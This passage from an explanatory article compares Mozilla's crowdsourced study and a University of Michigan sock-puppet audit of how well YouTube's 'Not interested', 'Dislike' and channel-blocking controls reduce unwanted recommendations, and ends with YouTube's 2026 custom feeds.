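The channel counts are a reason to treat the fall from 23 to 13 with caution. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 4 in 1,000 to about 1. Even if all of these were bad, that accounts for only 3 of the 10 bad recommendations the button is supposed to prevent. The other 7 would have to be similar videos from other channels, so the button would have to remove more than a third of those too. Mozilla did find that the button reduced them, but does not give the size of the reduction in the chapter's text.

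The starting figure of 2.3% is also an estimate. According to Mozilla's *YouTube video semantic similarity model (WT = with transcripts)*, the model found 91% of the similar pairs in a test, and 81% of the pairs it flagged were similar. But the test used pairs from the students' labelled set, more than a fifth of which were similar. Similar pairs are about ten times rarer among all recommendations, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. The researchers calibrated the model with the labelled pairs, but they have not published a separate test of the 2.3%.

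### From a small effect to a motive

"Does This Button Work?" says at the end of its quantitative chapter that YouTube has little interest in what users want, a claim Popular Science repeated, and that the company prefers "opaque methods that drive engagement regardless of the best interests of its users". The experiment did not test these claims, because the researchers did not vary what YouTube was trying to achieve or measure whether people would have been happier if the buttons had more influence on recommendations.

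The difference between the homepage and the sidebar could have at least two explanations. YouTube may set feedback aside when it has a better way to keep someone watching, which would support Mozilla. But a company trying only to please its viewers might also set feedback aside, because the video a person is watching now is often a better guide to what they want next than one they rejected last month.

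Evidence about motive would have to come from inside the company. Thoughtworks points out that Google runs many thousands of experiments on its users each year, though it publishes no separate figure for YouTube. If YouTube had tested giving the buttons more weight, found that people were more satisfied but watched less, and then dropped the change, that would support Mozilla's claim.

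## What did a later experiment find, and what control do viewers have now?

In August 2022, the month before Mozilla published its report, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the same four controls with scripted accounts instead of volunteers. "Not interested" was the most effective, and using it repeatedly removed an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on a chosen topic. It had been the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment, where it prevented 11% of bad recommendations.

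Liu and colleagues presented the work at an academic conference on the web and social media in June 2024. They praise Mozilla's large sample and accept that an experiment on real people reflects everyday use in a way that scripted accounts cannot. But Mozilla's participants could reject videos on any subject, so the results do not show how a button affects recommendations on one well-defined topic. The Michigan researchers also note that participants' later viewing and their use of YouTube's own buttons could have affected the results.

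### How the audit worked

The Michigan experiment was a sock puppet audit, in which scripted accounts act as users and record what the platform shows them. The researchers gave each account one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheists' active criticism of religion), the American political left or the American political right. Each account watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos from channels that earlier researchers had assigned to its topic. It then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single strategy 40 times.

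Some accounts pressed "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on the first homepage video about the topic, or refreshed the page if there was none. Other accounts deleted videos from their watch history, disliked videos they had already watched, or opened and disliked recommended videos on the topic. For comparison, some accounts watched politically neutral news, and some only refreshed the homepage.

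The researchers ran five accounts for each combination of topic and strategy, 140 in all, and 139 of them worked. They recorded each account's top ten recommendations on the homepage, and another ten beside a video, before it watched anything, after the 40 videos, and after the 40 rounds of its strategy. Two of the researchers then labelled the recommended channels as on or off topic.

Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%, depending on the topic. The table shows what happened to that share during the 40 rounds.

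| Strategy | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike watched videos | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
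| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

The audit measured these changes by comparing the same accounts before and after, while Mozilla compared working buttons with a placebo over the same period. The audit's figures also allow a comparison closer to Mozilla's. Averaged over the four topics, accounts that only refreshed ended with 34% of their homepage on topic, compared with 3.5% for accounts that used "Not interested" and 18% for those that used "Don't recommend channel". Those shares are about 90% and 47% lower than with refreshing alone.

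The 77% figure for deleting history is closer to the effect of starting again than of removing one unwanted video, because an account that has watched about 40 videos and deletes 40 has almost no history left. Someone with years of viewing would have far more to delete.

"Don't recommend channel" worked much as its name implies. Channels an account had rejected supplied at most 2% of its homepage afterwards, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24%. After "Not interested", rejected channels disappeared and other channels on the topic supplied only 0% to 10%. This breakdown by channel differs slightly from the main results, with 4% instead of 2% left for antitheism and 6% instead of 2% for the political right. Using those figures would lower the 88% to about 83%, but "Not interested" would still come first.

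### Recommendations beside a playing video

No strategy had a statistically significant effect on the sidebar. The accounts opened the same on-topic video each time they recorded the sidebar, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the video being played influences it more than anything the user did earlier. YouTube similarly says on its help page *How YouTube recommendations work* that it uses the current video as "the main signal" for what to play next, but relies mainly on watch history for the homepage. That would help explain why the controls also helped Mozilla's participants less in the sidebar.

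The audit could easily have missed a real effect, though. Among the antitheism accounts that watched neutral news, antitheism videos fell from 28% to 6% of the sidebar, and even that drop was not statistically significant.

### How far to trust the numbers

Each percentage in the table comes from about 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so one video changes it by two points. The researchers tested the changes with a signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements move consistently in one direction. If a strategy had no effect, the five accounts' percentages could rise or fall in 32 equally likely patterns. Even when all five fall, an exact two-sided test gives a probability of 2 in 32, or 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold the researchers used.

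They nevertheless report significant reductions in all four topics for "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". A one-sided test or a common approximation that is unreliable for such small samples could produce this result, but the paper does not specify which they used. The size of the changes is a safer guide. Across the four topics, "Not interested" cut the number of on-topic recommendations from about 57 in 200 to 7, while the number rose from about 52 to 68 in accounts that only refreshed. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could easily explain the gap between "Don't recommend channel" at 49% and disliking watched videos at 45%.

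Labelling whole channels also misses some on-topic videos. A recommended video about atheism counts as off topic if it comes from a science channel that only occasionally discusses atheism. Unlike most viewers, the accounts had watched almost nothing outside one political or religious topic. Runs lasted less than six hours on average, and the researchers took their last measurements straight after the 40 rounds, so the audit does not show whether the topic would have returned within a week.

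### Why "Not interested" did so differently in the two studies

In Mozilla's experiment, "Not interested" came last, but only one percentage point behind "Dislike", so its ranking means little. The gap between its 11% in that experiment and 88% in the later one is what needs explaining.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything made about five rejections each, on any mix of subjects, while the scripted accounts had up to 40 chances to reject the same topic. If each press removed 11% of what remained of a topic, 18 presses would remove about 88% of it. This only illustrates how small effects can add up, since Mozilla's 11% does not measure the effect of a single press on a single topic.

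Pressing "Don't recommend channel" repeatedly may help less than repeating the other controls, because each press removes only one channel and a topic can have a great many. When the audit's left-wing accounts had finished watching, left-wing videos made up 28% of their homepage, and nearly all of those came from channels the accounts had never watched. This could be why the button scored about the same in both studies, 43% and 49%, while every other control did much better in the audit. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Mozilla found that the button was also the best control at reducing similar videos from other channels.

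The two studies also measured different things. Mozilla combined homepage and sidebar recommendations, while the audit's 88% is for the homepage alone. Mozilla's students judged whether a recommendation resembled one particular rejected video. Another video from the same channel often would, so a button that removes channels does well on this measure. The Michigan researchers counted every recommendation on a broad topic, which favours a button whose effect spreads across channels. YouTube may also have received some presses in Mozilla's "Not interested" group as dislikes.

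What people watch afterwards can also matter. Mozilla's participants went on using YouTube for weeks or months, but the accounts pressing "Not interested" watched nothing more. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an experiment on TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an account to receive cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts and had them behave differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not interested". Marking the videos therefore reduced their share by 84.4% compared with watching them, but someone tired of cooking would probably skip them anyway, and compared with skipping the reduction was about 70%.

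Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen tests, covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts stopped rejecting a topic and started watching it again. The topic came back significantly in five of the fifteen tests for accounts that had used "Not interested", and in eleven for accounts that had only skipped videos. TikTok's recommender system is not the same as YouTube's, but the result makes it plausible that later viewing cancelled out some of the feedback from Mozilla's participants.

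Determining how much each of these differences contributed would require an experiment that varies them one at a time. The most useful version would have real users press a button different numbers of times on the same topic. The Michigan researchers recorded recommendations only before and after the 40 rounds, so their data do not show how many presses it took for the topic to vanish.

### What the audit means for YouTube's reply and for Mozilla's criticism

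YouTube's spokesperson had argued that "Not interested" applies to one video, and that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints. That may fairly describe what a single press is for, but it is wrong about what repeated presses can do, at least on the homepage in August 2022. There, the button removed videos from channels the account had never rejected and nearly cleared the page of right-wing politics.

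This also complicates YouTube's warning about echo chambers, because persistent viewers could already use one of its controls much like a topic filter. Liu and colleagues also worry that such controls could help people build media environments that "run counter to democratic norms" of diverse perspectives, and they ask policymakers to watch for this.

The audit also undercuts Engadget's headline, which said that "Dislike" "barely" works. One button could remove most of a topic, and even repeated dislikes reduced it by 30% to 45% on average. But few people will give feedback as persistently as a script. Mozilla found that participants without the extra one-click button gave about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched. At that rate, someone would have to watch more than 1,000 videos to give feedback 40 times across all subjects. Mozilla's small effect is therefore probably closer to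 what viewers get from normal use, and the audit's larger effect is closer to what the control can do when someone uses it relentlessly.

### Do people know the buttons exist?

The Michigan researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube. They kept the 274 who passed all the attention checks and weighted the sample by age and gender to resemble YouTube's adult US audience. The survey included screenshots, so people did not have to recognise a button by name.

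| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| "Remove from watch history" | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew of the control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come only from those who had also tried it, between 48 and 122 people per control. Although 44% of respondents did not know about the control that did best in the audit, most of those who did had used it, which suggests that many people would use the stronger controls if they could find them.

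The ratings resemble Mozilla's results more than the audit's, with "Don't recommend channel" first and history removal second. One would expect this if most people press a button a few times and stop. A missing channel may also be easier to notice than a gradual decline in a topic.

The layout of YouTube's pages may be one reason for the low awareness. When Superbloom mapped the controls in 2020, it found that the settings page offered people a choice over what they saw on YouTube but had no control for making that choice. Two pages were named "YouTube History", and links labelled "My Activity" led to different places depending on where they appeared. People who tried to manage their history could go in a circle without changing anything.

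Superbloom concluded that YouTube had made "intentional design choices" to serve its business. The map is good evidence that the controls were hard to find and understand, but neglect can also produce a confusing set of pages. Mozilla later acknowledged one improvement, a central hub for account and privacy settings.

### What YouTube offers in 2026

The audit's results are more than four years old, and recommender systems change. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers reran earlier sock puppet audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. The 88% figure therefore describes YouTube in 2022, and the button may work better or worse today.

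YouTube now describes the button more broadly. In January 2022 it treated "Not interested" as a sign that someone did not want a video or channel at that time. On its 2026 help page, YouTube says that videos viewers mark "Not interested", like those they dislike, "help to inform what to avoid recommending in the future". This description fits the audit better than the claim that the button concerns one video, though viewers still can't tell from it how much will change.

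YouTube describes "Don't recommend channel" less consistently. The British version of its instructions, *Manage your recommendations and search results*, still says viewers can "make sure" that a channel's videos do not appear. But *How YouTube recommendations work* calls the same button a "signal" that the viewer probably did not enjoy the channel's content. A viewer who reads only the instructions would expect a block, but Mozilla's evidence that channels sometimes came back better fits the description of a signal.

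In March 2026 YouTube also published questions and answers about its controls. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out that they do not explain whether viewers need to press "Not interested" more than once. The two studies differ most on this point, and a sentence of advice from YouTube about it would help viewers more than another button. PPC Land also found no documented way to exclude a topic or keyword.

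When viewers choose a topic at the top of the homepage, such as "Learning", YouTube lets them mark a video as "Not" that topic. Doing so reports that the video is in the wrong category. It is not a request for fewer videos on the topic, though the option looks like a way to block it.

The biggest change since the dispute is the custom feed, which lets people describe in writing what they want to watch. YouTube began testing it in 2025, and Android Authority described the test as a way to ask for more or less of something. In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would turn the test into a full feature (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). The rollout began on 22 October (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). Viewers can keep three feeds, or eight if they pay for YouTube Premium. They must be signed in,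 be in the United States, use English, be at least 13 and have their watch history switched on.

Superbloom, Mozilla and the Michigan researchers had all complained that people could only react to videos YouTube had already recommended. Custom feeds address this. Ricks had said in 2022 that platforms could ask people what they want, and YouTube now does. Despite its earlier concern about echo chambers, YouTube also lets viewers narrow what they see to a subject of their choice, as long as they do it by asking for what they want to see.

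Custom feeds do much less for someone who wants to avoid a subject. On its help page for the test version, YouTube gives examples of requests, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, but does not explain whether a request can exclude anything. The custom feed appears alongside the main homepage. Videos watched there are added to the viewer's watch history and may influence the main homepage, but a viewer who wants war footage off that page still has to reject it one video or one channel at a time.
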